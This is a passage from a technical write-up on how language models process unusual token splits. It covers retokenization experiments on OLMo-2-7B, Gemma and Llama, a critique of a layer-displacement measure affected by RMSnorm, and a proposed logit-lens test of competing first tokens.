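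Models also differ in how well they handle unusual splits. When Yang and colleagues split questions into single characters, Gemma-2-9B lost 3.5–7.8 points of accuracy on four tests, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B lost 30.8–35.8. They then removed the direction that corresponds to the normal token from the characters' hidden states. Removing it from an early layer onward made the answers much less accurate, but starting at a later layer had little effect. The models evidently rebuild the usual tokens early on and use them to understand the question.

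Repeated words are a harder test, because a model can copy them piece by piece. Cao and Rimell measured the loss on multi-token words in news articles. The loss averaged 12.15 when a word first appeared, 4.11 when it reappeared in the same split, and 20.40 when it reappeared in a different one. Their model could hardly use the earlier occurrence if the pieces had changed. Some of the increase probably comes from the new split itself being unusual.

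In longer translations, Chatzi and colleagues also saw that after one of OpenAI's GPT-4o models had written a word in a non-canonical split, it usually used the same split again. Token induction heads would produce this behavior because they copy the pieces already in the text.

A newer experiment gives a different result. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) showed OLMo-2-7B a re-split passage, told it that the next passage was identical, and measured how well it predicted that second passage in its canonical split. (In their title, *retokenization* means re-splitting the input, not writing words in pieces.) The loss fell from about 2.5 nats per token without the first passage to 0.06 with it, which corresponds to a typical probability of 94% for each canonical token. The model can't do this just by copying pieces, because many of the required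 tokens don't occur in the first passage. It must recognize the words or their spelling and then write them in the usual way.

This result may differ from the 2021 one partly because OLMo had to move from unusual splits to canonical ones, which its training favors, whereas Cao and Rimell also tested words that recurred in unusual splits. Their model was also older and was given no instruction that the texts matched. OLMo developed the ability gradually during training, as re-split context reduced the loss more and more while the loss without context leveled off.

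### Why the final layer looks different

Jain and colleagues also compared OLMo-2-7B's internal states for normal and re-split versions of programming problems. They re-split each token of the text with a probability of 0.5 and took the state at the prompt's last token. At each layer they calculated the displacement

x = h(re-split) − h(canonical)

and reported the length of its average over many splits, along with its variance. Both measures shrank during training. The exception was layer 32, the final one, where the average displacement grew.

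According to the paper, layer 32 differs from layer 31 only by the final normalization. OLMo uses a version called RMSnorm, which divides each number in the state by the state's root mean square r and multiplies it by a learned scale g:

y = g · h / r,  where r = √(average of h²)

If r is about the same for both versions of the prompt, the displacement after normalization is approximately g · x / r. It can grow while x shrinks if r shrinks faster or g increases enough. For example, using invented numbers with g = 1, an early displacement of 4 with r = 10 becomes 0.4, and a later displacement of 2 with r = 4 becomes 0.5.

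So normalization can explain the exception, and it must if the two layers differ in no other way. But the same reasoning weakens the finding for the other layers. Their displacements may have shrunk because the vectors got shorter during training rather than because the two versions became more alike. A measure that ignores length, such as x divided by the length of h(canonical) or the angle between the two states, would distinguish these explanations. Jain and colleagues don't report one, so their experiment doesn't show how much the internal representations converge.

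The study's description of the layers may also depend on its numbering. OLMo-2-7B has 32 layers, and the widely used Transformers library counts the embedding as state 0, so state 31 comes before the last layer and state 32 comes after both that layer and the normalization. If the study used this numbering, the last layer's attention and MLP could also contribute to the growth.

Prompts with typing errors showed the same pattern, with displacements shrinking in every layer except the last, so the exception isn't specific to splits. The model's answers are better evidence that it learns to tolerate re-splitting. Its success rate on re-split programming problems rose during training, especially once the developers fine-tuned it on instructions, but stayed below its rate on normal prompts. Among the model families tested, Qwen3-8B had the smallest gap between the two rates, and Gemma and Pythia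 models had much larger gaps.

### Competing first pieces inside the model

None of these studies tracks the probabilities of two possible first pieces of the same word from layer to layer. Jain and colleagues track how splitting the input differently changes the model's state, but not how probability divides between *n* and *nap* as outputs. Kaplan and colleagues measure only the final choice between the new token and the old piece.

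The logit lens could track this competition, because each first piece has its own column in the unembedding matrix. For *tongueless*, an experimenter could compare the scores of *tong* and *tongue* at each layer, just before Gemma writes the word. If the model selects the word first and the split only in its late layers, both scores should rise together and separate only near the end. The test would need texts in which *tongueless* fits but the word *tongue* doesn't, because otherwise the score of *tongue* could rise as a prediction of that word.
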